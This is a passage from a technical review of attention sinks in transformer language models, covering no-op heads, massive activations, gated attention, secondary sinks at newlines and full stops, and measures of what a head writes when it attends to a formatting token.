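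Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task perfectly with no sink. It replaces softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and divides the result by the number of tokens after the marker. At the trigger, every token after the marker gets the same positive score, which produces the average. Everywhere else, all the scores are zero, so the weights and the output are also zero. Trained ReLU models reached comparable accuracy with almost no attention on the marker.

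The theorem goes further than the informal argument because it rules out every alternative for this task, including spreading and cancellation. Its relevance to language models depends on how closely the work of their heads resembles this task. The theorem's multi-layer models consist of attention alone, with no feed-forward layers or residual stream, though Ran-Milo added residual connections in the multi-layer experiments. The theorem also concerns models whose error approaches zero, whereas a real head can tolerate some noise, which other heads may correct.

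It also doesn't cover newlines or full stops. The only silent position in the task is the start marker, and Ran-Milo leaves other special tokens to future work. He suggests that a model penalised for attending to the marker might recreate the sink elsewhere, but he did not test this. A newline would be a natural candidate for the new sink.

### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues agree that sinks let heads do almost nothing, but they explain the benefit in terms of the whole network. After many attention layers have mixed information across a long text, the hidden states at different positions can become too similar to be useful. A sink slows this by drawing weight away from the rest of the text.

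There is an upper limit on how much a small change at one token can affect the final state of another. The limit adds up all the paths between the two positions, and each path counts in proportion to the product of the attention weights along it. A path through three layers with a weight of 0.5 at each step counts for 0.125. If a sink takes most of the weight and leaves 0.1 at each step, the same path counts for only 0.001. Since the number of paths grows with depth and context length, sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts.

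To test whether the start marker limits mixing between tokens, researchers changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the hidden states changed. The change spread much further when they removed the marker. But removing a marker that a model has learned to rely on can disrupt the model in other ways, so increased mixing may not be the only cause.

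Barbero and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on context length. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, with contexts from 128 to 2,048 tokens. The models trained with 128-token contexts formed almost no sinks, and sinks became much more common as the context grew, while validation loss stayed comparable. This supports the over-mixing account, but it also fits the simpler one. In a longer text, more irrelevant tokens receive some weight, so an idle head needs a stronger sink to keep their combined share small.

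The evidence on depth comes from three released models. In Llama 3.1 8B, 46% of heads give the start marker an average weight above 0.8, compared with 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. These models have 32, 80 and 126 layers, but the number of heads per layer also rises, from 32 to 128. A model with more heads may have more specialised heads, which would be idle more often.

The last experiments vary how training texts are packed. Developers usually join documents end to end and cut the result into chunks of equal length. When Barbero and colleagues placed a start marker at the beginning of every chunk, 90.8% of heads used it as a sink, meaning they gave it an average weight above 0.3. Deleting the marker after training removed the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Without any start marker in training, 65.2% of heads used whichever token came first as a sink, and the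 loss was 2.70. A model thus comes to depend on the marker because training always supplies it, since a model trained without one does about as well.

Two results from these experiments are some evidence against the view that widespread sinks protect the model. When tokens could attend only within their own document and training included no start marker, 28.2% of heads had a sink at the first token, compared with 90.6% when a start marker was fixed in place. The loss was 2.67 in both cases. The additional sink heads therefore brought no measurable benefit at this model size, though deeper models might need them more.

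The two accounts are compatible, and these experiments do not distinguish between them, because both predict more sinks in longer contexts and larger models. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* proposes that sinks also serve to bias individual heads toward short-range dependencies.

### Sinks as learned key biases

Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B, the first token's key vector is shorter than those of other tokens but points in nearly the same direction as most queries, so it scores highly with most of them. They compare the first token to a key bias, a learned key that belongs to no token and absorbs weight without contributing a value. The extra position with a value of zero is such a bias, and adding it moved the sink off the first token completely. Adding a learned value without a key left the sink on the first token.

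Training determines whether and where the sink forms. In the researchers' small models, it appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps, and it disappeared when they cut the training data far enough. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, raised the share of sink heads from 18.2% to 41.1%, although the loss got slightly worse. When they replaced the first two tokens of every training chunk with random ones, the sink moved to the second token. When they put a fixed token in second or third place, the sink moved to that position.

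This account explains where the sink forms better than the no-op argument does. A start marker works well as a sink because it is the same token in the same position every time. A newline is also always the same token, but its position varies. Gu and colleagues leave sinks at full stops and newlines to future work.

### Giving heads another way to do nothing

If heads use sinks because they have no other way to stay silent, giving them one should remove the sink. A learned key with a value of zero does this by adding a term to the softmax denominator:

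$$\text{output}_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j}{e^{s_i^*} + \sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score of token $j$ and $s_i^*$ is the score of the learned key. If the extra term is four times the sum for the real tokens, the real tokens' weights add up to 0.2 and the head's output shrinks accordingly. GPT-OSS uses a learned term of the same kind.

Gated attention multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the hidden state at the current position, and leaves the softmax weights unchanged. A gate of 0.02 shrinks an output vector of length 4 to length 0.08. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports no attention sink in models trained this way on 3.5 trillion tokens. In the table below, the before-and-after figures for gating come from that paper, as quoted by Rizwan and colleagues, and the other two rows come from Gu and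 colleagues.

| Change | Parameters | First-token measure | Before | After | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, no normalisation | 1 billion | Heads with mean weight above 0.3 | 45.1% | 2.5% | Loss 3.07 to 3.10 |
| Learned key, zero value | 60 million | Heads with mean weight above 0.3 | 18.2% | 0.0% | Loss 3.73 to 3.72 |
| Gated output | 15 billion | Share of all attention | 46.7% | 4.8% | Long-text score 31.7 to 58.8 |

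Quality holds in all three cases, apart from a slight loss with the sigmoid. Gating improves results on a test with 128,000 tokens of context, but removing the sink may not be the reason, since the gate also lets the model compute functions that it otherwise could not. The gated model also shows that weights summing to 1 are not enough to produce a strong sink, and that the head must also lack another way to bring its output close to zero.

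These figures cover only the first token. The weights in a gated model still sum to 1, so the weight that leaves the start marker must go to other tokens, and the figures do not show how much of it goes to newlines or full stops. Results from image models are a reason for caution, because Fesser and colleagues found that gating removed the sinks with tiny value vectors but increased the number of sinks that send a substantial shared vector to many positions.

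Diffusion language models provide the most direct test of whether a sink needs content. These models fill in masked tokens over several steps, and every position can see every other. Their sinks move between steps, often among the masked tokens. In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) added a token that all others can see but that attends only to itself. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 44.7% to 55.5% on easy science questions and from 35.2% to 48.9% on a sentence-completion test, though it fell on one of the eight benchmarks.

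They then fixed the added token's value vector at zero in every layer. Scores on five benchmarks stayed within one point of the learned version's, so the token helps without supplying any information. Attention still goes to a formatting token in this case, because the added token is itself a marker with no content.

Gating was less reliable in these models. It improved most scores at 0.5 billion parameters, but at 1.5 billion it lowered accuracy on the science questions from 65.5% to 53.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding gates to a model with existing weights may make training unstable.

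### The position in September 2026

Newer designs combine gated attention with layers that do not use softmax. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, carry information forward in a fixed-size state, and the other 24 use gated attention. Kimi K3's developers report benchmark scores for contexts of up to a million tokens, but no measurements of where the attention goes. The published measurements for gated attention cover contexts of up to 128,000 tokens.

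Rizwan and colleagues could not close this gap with their own models, which they tested on at most 768 tokens. Adding a gate reduced first-token attention from 31.6% to 26.1%, well within the variation between runs. The gates stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.69, compared with 0.12 in the large gated model. Evidently, a model must also learn to close its gates. The team's small versions of the Kimi design did not learn the retrieval task, so they provide little evidence about whether such a model reads its context well.

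The criteria for a future test of the released model were set in advance. First-token attention below 5% at every length will count as a fix, and above 20% at any length will count as a failure.

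## How a token without content comes to attract attention

A model can be designed with a learned key that belongs to no token and can score well with most queries. A standard transformer has no such key, so training has to create an equivalent at the position of an actual token. In many decoders, an early feed-forward layer adds a few enormous values to the hidden state at one position. Normalisation, which rescales a hidden state before a layer uses it, then leaves little besides those values. The key computed from the result is therefore nearly the same in every text, and in many heads it outscores the keys of all the other tokens.

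### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured these very large values in models of the time. They call a value a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state.

| Model | Largest | Second largest | Median | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 | First token; first full stop or newline |
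| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 0.4 | First token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 0.3 | First token; delimiters; some words, such as "and" and "of" |

In LLaMA2-7B, the hidden states of a short sentence contain about 40,000 values at each layer, and at most four of them are massive. These massive values always occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533. They appear after layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. On the shed prompt, we would expect them at "The" and at the full stop after "shed", but not at the newline, because the full stop comes before it.

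These values hardly depend on the text. Setting four of them to zero at layer 2 raised the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity. Replacing them with their averages over 100 texts left it at 5.47. The model therefore depends on the values being present, but does not use them to carry information about the text.

### From a large value to a high score

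Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the origin of these values in Llama and Qwen models. In LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward part of layer 2 writes them. It multiplies two projections of its input, and for a few output dimensions the result is close to the square of a single projection:

$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the normalised hidden state, $\lambda_k$ is a large constant for dimension $k$, and $s$ is a direction that all the affected dimensions share. Because of the squaring, a state with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to $s$ produces 64 times as much output as one with a similarity of 0.1. Because the dimensions share $s$, they spike together in fixed proportions.

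Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, found a single unit in the same layer that responds strongly only to the first token. It writes to a few dimensions, including 2533, one of the two that Sun, Chen and colleagues had identified.

Later layers add far smaller amounts to these dimensions, so the spike lasts until a feed-forward layer near the end adds the same values with the opposite sign. This may be why An and colleagues found that some heads in the final layer no longer have an extreme position.

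Before an attention layer reads a hidden state, most current decoders divide the state by its Euclidean length and multiply it by the square root of the number of values it contains. Suppose a state of 4,096 values contains 2,600 and −1,500, and the rest have magnitudes of about 0.2. Its length is about 3,000, so normalisation multiplies every value by 64/3,000, or about 0.021. The two large values become about 55 and −32, and the others shrink to magnitudes of about 0.004. If all the values had magnitudes of 0.2, normalisation would instead raise those magnitudes to 1.

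The rest of the content at a spiking position is thus more than 200 times smaller than it would be elsewhere. The next layer receives almost identical inputs from two spiking positions with different content, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured cosine similarities close to 1 between them. A full stop with a massive activation can therefore pass on very little about the preceding sentence while the spike lasts. The information may still be in the residual stream, where layers after the spike could read it.

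The key at a spiking position depends on only a few rows of the key matrix, so it is nearly constant too. In sink heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to one another's keys. Sun, Chen and colleagues found this in LLaMA2-7B from layer 3 onwards, where many scores between ordinary tokens are negative and those for spiking tokens are slightly positive. Softmax can then give a spiking position most of the weight. For example, if it scores 1 and fourteen other positions score −4 each, it receives 0.91 of the weight.

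### Whether a sink needs a massive activation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training variants of a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the share of sink heads by the measure that Gu and colleagues introduced.

| Change | Largest activation | Sink heads | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
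| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Bounded function applied to each value, instead of normalisation | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

Three of the changes removed most of the spike and left the sinks in place. The last made the spike ten times larger while most of the sinks disappeared. Massive activations are therefore a common route to a sink in standard models, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient. (The last row is also evidence for the same paper's proposal that sinks bias heads toward nearby tokens.)

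Rizwan and colleagues found a similar separation in their much smaller models, where adding a gate halved the largest hidden values without clearly changing first-token attention.

### What is special about the first position

The feed-forward layer can only amplify a position that already differs from the others. Which token occupies that position matters little. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first in a text, but the same tokens rarely did so when placed later.

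What sets the first token apart is that it can attend only to itself. Each head therefore outputs the token's own value vector, while at later positions it outputs a mixture. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, estimate how mixing affects the length of the output $c$. If all value vectors have length 1 and the same cosine similarity $\alpha$ to a common direction, but are otherwise unrelated, then

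$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c \rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

where $p_i$ are the attention weights. The first token gives itself a weight of 1, so its output has length 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and equal weights on 16 tokens, the length is about 0.54. The measured decline is gentler. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average length falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.82 at the second and 0.59 after 64 tokens. Length alone thus seems a weak way to tell the first two positions apart.

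Li and colleagues tested the role of mixing directly. In LLaMA2-7B, they stopped the token at index 10 from attending to anything before it and left attention from later tokens unchanged. The token became a sink, which is good evidence that being cut off from earlier text creates the sink, whatever the token's position.

They could also create a sink by amplifying the difference between a token's attention output and the average output. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not create one, so the output's size alone cannot be the cue.

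It is less clear what the cue is. Li and colleagues emphasise that the first position's output varies more from text to text, while Peng and colleagues emphasise that its direction is more consistent. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, though both fit the experiment at index 10.

In models that always begin with a start marker, the sink could instead depend on the marker's embedding. Peng and colleagues tested this by removing the marker. In Llama-3.2-1B, the share of heads with a first-position sink fell from 90.3% to 79.5%, but almost all of the drop was in the first two layers. From the third layer onwards, the share was 91.5% with the marker and 90.9% without it. In Mistral-7B, the overall share fell from 87.5% to 1.9%. They attribute this to Mistral's sliding window, which prevents later tokens in a long text from attending to its start, so the model never learns to use the first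 position itself.

They next repeated the first token up to eight times and measured the loss on the rest of the text. Gu and colleagues showed that the copies have identical hidden states in models like these, so each one looks like a first token.

Beginning a text with eight start markers instead of one raised Llama-3.2-1B's loss from 3.22 to 3.92. When the text had no start marker, beginning it with eight copies of its first token instead of one raised the loss from 3.32 to 3.66. For Mistral, the increases were 0.47 and 0.05. Peng and colleagues conclude that a sink based on position is more stable than one based on the marker's embedding. But unfamiliar input may explain part of the difference, because a row of eight start markers is probably unlike anything in training, whereas real texts do repeat words.

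### The circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 has two components that Llama lacks: its position vectors and a learned bias in every query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, show how these combine to produce the sink. Leaving out the key bias and scaling, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = (W_q x_i)\cdot(W_k x_j) + b_q \cdot (W_k x_j)$$

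where $x$ is the normalised hidden state, $W_q$ and $W_k$ are the query and key matrices, and $b_q$ is the query bias. The second term does not depend on the querying position $i$, and it is unusually large for the first position. The first feed-forward layer turns that position's vector into a signal with massive activations, in the same dimensions where the second term is most sensitive.

The researchers intervened on the 124-million-parameter model using 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, drawn equally from ordinary language, mathematics and code. They measured the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of the input to the first position, in layers 4 to 11.

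| Intervention | Weight on first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first position the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Make the same swap with the raw position vectors | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all feed-forward layers | 0.283 |
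| Zero the three key-matrix columns for the massive activations | 0.367 |
| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 |

The controls are strong evidence that the sink depends on the processed position signal and not on the token. They are also consistent with the finding that GPT-2's sink persists when the input is one token repeated. But the query bias accounts for only part of the effect. Without it, the first position still receives about seven times the weight it would get if attention were spread evenly.

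Ran-Milo and colleagues do not claim that other models use this circuit. Many other models have no query bias, and sinks also form in models without position encodings or without feed-forward layers. In a model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues built from attention layers alone, 73.9% of heads had a sink. A method that removes the sink from GPT-2 by changing one component may therefore fail in other models.

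### Full stops and newlines

These interventions establish how a sink forms at the first position, and Li and colleagues' experiment extends part of that account to a token made to resemble the first one. Most of the evidence for punctuation and newlines is observational, and it also depends on whether the input begins with a start marker. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) points out that Sun, Chen and colleagues omitted the marker by default, although models usually run with one.

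According to *House of Cards* (2024), when text given to Mistral-7B has no start marker, the massive activation falls on the first full stop instead of the first token. Placing a marker at the start moves the massive activation from the full stop to the marker. If the marker comes after the full stop, both have one. A full stop can thus become a sink in Mistral because the usual sink is missing. Attention may also go to the full stop when the first-position sink disappears from Mistral in Peng and colleagues' test.

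Activations also spike at the first full stop in some newer designs. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that combine softmax attention with linear attention, which takes less computation. The strongest spikes in "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." occur at "Summer" and the first full stop. In models where softmax layers are rare, the spikes appear just before those layers, which suggests that the model produces them for softmax attention to use.

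Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that models store a constant at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops, because overwriting these tokens loses little information. Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that the embeddings of full stops and newlines align with the learned scaling in normalisation, which makes their normalised states unusually large. In their account, many early-layer heads at these tokens then attend mostly to the token itself. The heads' output resembles that at a first token, and the feed-forward layer amplifies it in the same way.

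In the experiment at index 10, a token that attended only to itself became a sink, which supports the last part of this account. But the account does not explain why only the first full stop or newline has massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, since every full stop in a text starts from the same embedding.

Most punctuation may not involve this mechanism. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that tokens at boundaries in the text received 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention per occurrence as content tokens, but had a similar median magnitude in the massive-activation dimensions (0.71, compared with 0.73). Moderately higher attention to a newline therefore doesn't indicate a massive activation there.

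### Secondary sinks

Some tokens become sinks only later in the network. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call these secondary sinks. They call a sink primary if it forms in the same layer as the start marker's sink and lasts as long. They looked for both kinds in 11 model families, using DeepSeek-14B's long solutions to competition mathematics problems. The table covers 30 of these solutions.

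| Model | Layer where primary sinks form | Layers where most secondary sinks form | Secondary sinks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B | 4 | 22 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 11 and 12 | 32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 16 | 134 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6 | 8 and 9 | 7,662 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 | 7 to 9 | 33,727 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | None | 0 |

Wong and colleagues say secondary sinks appear mainly in middle layers. That fits DeepSeek-14B, but in the two largest Qwen3 models most secondary sinks form within three layers of the primary sinks. Llama, CodeLlama and Mathstral have no secondary sinks.

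In Qwen3-14B, newlines and spaces each made up about 20% of the secondary sinks, and four digits together made up about a third. A digit in a mathematical solution is usually content, though Wong and colleagues call these tokens semantically uninformative. Newlines are common in such texts, so their share of the sinks does not show that a newline is especially likely to become one. In DeepSeek-14B, only two or three tokens per text become secondary sinks, so almost no newlines do.

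Secondary sinks form by a mechanism similar to the one at the first position. In DeepSeek-14B, future secondary sinks look like ordinary tokens until the feed-forward part of layer 22 turns their states toward the start marker's direction and makes those states much larger. But by layer 19, these tokens already form a cluster distinct from other uninformative tokens, and replacing their activations in earlier layers with those of an average token often prevents them from becoming sinks.

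The researchers found some sinks from their attention weights, then identified the rest as tokens whose hidden states had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the start marker's. The results would therefore miss any later sink that forms in another way.

Secondary sinks last between 2 and 22 layers, or up to about half of the network. Those created by larger feed-forward outputs last longer and draw more attention, though still less than the first token. Secondary sinks are also far more common in models trained further on mathematics, with 68,709 in Qwen2-Math-7B compared with 7 in Qwen2-7B. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that secondary sinks support reasoning. But the two models also encode position with different settings, so the mathematical training may not be the only cause.

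In DeepSeek-14B, attention to the start marker is lowest in the middle layers, where the secondary sinks appear. Wong and colleagues suggest that secondary sinks compensate for the weaker first-token sink. The overlap in layers fits this explanation, but attention weights must sum to 1, so a new sink would take some weight from the start marker even if it weren't compensating for anything. Researchers could test the explanation directly by weakening the first-token sink and checking whether more secondary sinks form.

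## What a head writes when it attends to a formatting token

A sink's key vector explains why the sink receives so much weight. The head's contribution to the residual stream then depends on the sink's value vector, which an attention map doesn't show. Researchers correct for this omission in two ways. The simpler method multiplies the attention weight by the value vector's length, and a newer one also accounts for the vector's direction. The two methods can give different results for the same newline, because a vector with nonzero length may add nothing to the output or even cancel part of it.

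### Weight times length

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed the simpler correction and applied it to BERT. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of its value vector, measured after the head's final matrix because that matrix can stretch or shrink the vector.

On the Wikipedia data Clark and colleagues had used, the weights again concentrated on [CLS], [SEP], full stops and commas. After the correction, all these tokens generally contributed little. The more weight [SEP] received, the shorter its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was weaker for [CLS] (−0.34) and for full stops and commas (−0.25), and close to zero for all other tokens (−0.06).

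Short vectors are enough to explain why attention to [SEP] had such small gradients in the test by Clark and colleagues. Kobayashi and colleagues take the short vectors as support for the no-op reading, but this support is weaker for punctuation, where attention weight and vector length offset each other much less.

Punctuation may also have short vectors because it is common. In BERT, rarer words have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while a word's frequency is almost unrelated to its attention weight (0.06). The full stop and the comma are the second and third most frequent of about 30,000 words, so we would expect them to have short vectors even if they were not sinks.

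Kobayashi and colleagues also applied this correction to a German-to-English translation model, where weight times length matched source words to target words more accurately than weight alone. The correction seems better than deleting the attention to all non-content tokens, as Mutisya and Mugane did, because it measures whether the end marker supplied anything instead of assuming that it did not.

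Decoder models show a similar contrast. *SinkRouter* (2026) reports that the start marker's value vector has near-zero length across layers, while other tokens' value vectors are much longer. According to *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), the value vectors of all tokens except the first are nearly equal in length within each head. Multiplying attention weights by these lengths therefore greatly lowers the first token's share but should leave the order of the other tokens in a head mostly unchanged.

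### Contribution weights

Lengths cannot show whether vectors reinforce or cancel one another. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore measure how much of each weighted vector lies along the head's output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\, a_{ij} v_j\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = a_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i, v_j)$$

Here $o_i$ is the output at position $i$, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, and $v_j$ is the value vector after the head's final matrix. They call $c_{ij}$ a contribution weight. The contribution weights at a position sum to 1, because the weighted vectors sum to $o_i$. Unlike attention weights, they can be negative or greater than 1. A negative weight means the token's vector points against the output.

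Suppose a head attends to three tokens and its value vectors have only two numbers each.

| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Weighted vector | Share by weight times length | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newline | 0.90 | (−0.05, 0.05) | (−0.045, 0.045) | 18.6% | 0.7% |
| "Paris" | 0.06 | (3, 1) | (0.18, 0.06) | 55.3% | 65.7% |
| "capital" | 0.04 | (1, 2) | (0.04, 0.08) | 26.1% | 33.6% |

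The output is the sum of the weighted vectors, (0.175, 0.185), and its squared length is about 0.065. The inner product of the newline's weighted vector with the output is 0.175 × (−0.045) + 0.185 × 0.045 = 0.00045, which is 0.7% of that squared length. The newline's weighted vector is nonzero but almost perpendicular to the output.

If we change the newline's value vector to (−0.1, 0) and keep the attention map and the other value vectors the same, the output becomes (0.13, 0.14). The newline's contribution falls to about −32%, while "Paris" rises to 87% and "capital" to 45%. Measured by weight times length, the newline's share instead rises from 19% to 24%.

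Removing a token can change the output even when its contribution is near zero. If we drop the newline's vector from the first version, the output becomes (0.22, 0.14), which has almost the same length but points 14 degrees away. Contribution weights measure only the part of a vector that lies along the output, so they don't reflect this change in direction.

The result also depends on which output we compare each vector with. Cunningham and Muça Cirone mostly use the combined output of all the heads in a layer. Suppose a second head writes (2, 0) at the same position. The combined output then points mainly along the first axis, where the newline's original value is negative, and the newline's contribution changes from 0.7% to −1.9%. Using the combined output keeps an idle head from looking important. If we used only that head's output, a newline with all of the head's attention weight would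 contribute 100%, however short the output was.

### Removing tokens to test the measure

If a measure of importance is accurate, removing the tokens it ranks highest should damage the model's predictions, and removing those it ranks lowest should not. Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested this on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, using school mathematics problems and educational web pages of up to 512 tokens. In each head, they averaged each token's score over later querying positions, set the value vectors of a chosen fraction of tokens to zero, and recorded the change in perplexity.

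The researchers compared four measures: attention weight, weight times length, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute contribution weight. Contribution weights did best, and plain attention weights generally did worst. Accounting for direction improved the results more than any other step. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, contribution weights also let the researchers remove more tokens before accuracy fell on several question-answering and language tests.

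The intervention suits this measure to some extent. Setting a token's value to zero removes the token's weighted vector, and the contribution weight measures that vector's component along the output. The test is still informative because perplexity also depends on how all the later layers process the change.

The main test leaves out sinks, which is a more serious limit for the study of formatting tokens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone excluded every token with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the start marker, because deleting such tokens disproportionately hurts the attention-based measures. The main results therefore show that contribution weights rank ordinary tokens well, but not whether they rank sinks correctly.

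In an appendix, Cunningham and Muça Cirone repeat the test with sinks included. Ranking tokens by attention weight put the sinks at the top, and removing them made the models collapse immediately. Ranking by contribution weight put them lower, so the loss rose more smoothly. By their criterion, a measure is better if removing its top tokens does more damage, so attention weights did better here. The two nonetheless conclude that attention "erroneously" identifies sinks as the most critical tokens.

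Removing low-ranked tokens shows the same problem. Qwen3-8B has several sinks, and most of the measures rank some of them low, so its predictions deteriorated early. A model can evidently depend on a token that contributes little to the output. One possible reason is that the researchers zeroed value vectors in every layer, and zeroing the first token's value in early layers may prevent the sink from forming.

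### First tokens and later tokens

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also tested how well one or two of the formula's three factors predict the contribution weight. For LLaMA-3.1-8B on web text, they fitted a straight line to the contribution weight using either a single factor or the product of two. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line explains.

| Factors | First token | Later tokens |
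|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Relative length | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Cosine | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Weight × length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Weight × cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Length × cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 |

The mathematics problems gave similar values. For later tokens, the attention weight predicts contribution moderately well, and predicts it well when combined with the value vector's direction. For the first token, the weight is almost no help in predicting contribution, and the value vector's length and direction explain most of the variation.

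The low $R^2$ shows only that differences in attention weight explain little of the variation in the first token's contribution. Cunningham and Muça Cirone describe that contribution as independent of the token's attention scores, which is too strong, because the weight is a factor in the formula and a first token with no weight would contribute nothing.

On average, the first token in LLaMA-3.1-8B receives 70.8% of the attention and contributes 14.2% of the attention output. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the figures are 63.2% and 24.3%. (The results for the 3B and 8B models are identical to three decimal places, so one set is probably a copying error.)

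The sink also makes attention among the remaining tokens look more selective than it is. In the 8B model, the average entropy of a head's weights, a measure of how widely they are spread, rises from 1.21 to 2.61 when we leave out the first token.

### Whether sinks suppress or idle

Cunningham and Muça Cirone claim that sinks actively suppress information from other tokens, whereas the no-op argument holds that a sink is useful because it writes almost nothing. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the value vectors of later tokens have an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 to one another and about −0.2 to the first token's value vector. A head that gives many later tokens a little weight each will therefore build up a vector in the direction they share, even if none of them is relevant. Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose that the sink's opposing vector cancels this buildup.

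They model the length of the head's output as

$$\lVert o\rVert^2 \approx a^2\lVert v_s\rVert^2 + 2a(1-a)\gamma + (1-a)^2\kappa^2$$

where $a$ is the sink's weight, $v_s$ is its value vector, $\kappa$ is the length of the other tokens' average vector, and $\gamma$ is the inner product of that average with $v_s$. If $\gamma$ is negative, the output is shortest at some weight below 1. A sink that only absorbed weight, with a value of zero, would give the shortest output at a weight of exactly 1. The researchers found that outputs in LLaMA-3.1-8B are indeed shortest at intermediate weights.

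We can estimate how much the opposition matters from the reported cosines. We assume that a head divides its remaining weight evenly over many words whose value vectors have length 1, and that the sink's value vector has length 0.2.

| Sink's weight | Output length | Component along the words' shared direction | Output length with a zero-valued sink | Sink's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0% |
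| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 | −5% |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0% |
| 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.09 | 0 | 100% |

In this example, most of the reduction comes from the weight on the sink, and a sink with a value of zero would produce nearly the same reduction. When that weight is above two-thirds, the opposing vector makes the output longer than a zero vector would. But the opposing vector removes more of the words' shared direction. With a weight of 0.75 on the sink, it leaves a component of 0.04 along that direction, compared with 0.11 for a zero-valued sink, and the rest of the output is a constant that comes from the sink itself.

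The example also shows how a sink can oppose the words and still have a positive average contribution, as the first token does in the Llama models. When the sink receives most of the attention weight, the output is mostly the sink's own vector.

The most direct evidence that the sink does something comes from an intervention on LLaMA-3.1-8B. Cunningham and Muça Cirone multiplied the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 by factors between 1 and 0, on 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens each. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank. The vector is already short, and shrinking it further should make little difference if the sink does nothing, so this model's predictions seem to depend on what the sink writes.

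If removing the vector that a head writes when it attends to a formatting token raises perplexity, the model may need that vector to cancel what the head writes from the words, or later layers may have adapted to it as a constant input. A test that removed only the component opposing the words' contribution, and kept the rest of the vector, could distinguish these explanations.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also report that when they set the sink's value to zero, the short outputs of weakly active heads moved into the narrow range of directions that contains 90% of the other tokens' value vectors. This is unsurprising, because without the sink each output is a positively weighted sum of the other tokens' value vectors. The result confirms the geometry but is weak evidence about its purpose.

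### No-op and broadcast

When a head attends to a sink from every position and the sink's value vector is not small, the head adds nearly the same vector at every position. Fesser and colleagues call this a broadcast. They contrast it with an adaptive no-op, in which only selected queries attend to a sink whose value vector is near zero, so the head adds almost nothing at those positions. Both appear as a vertical stripe on an attention map.

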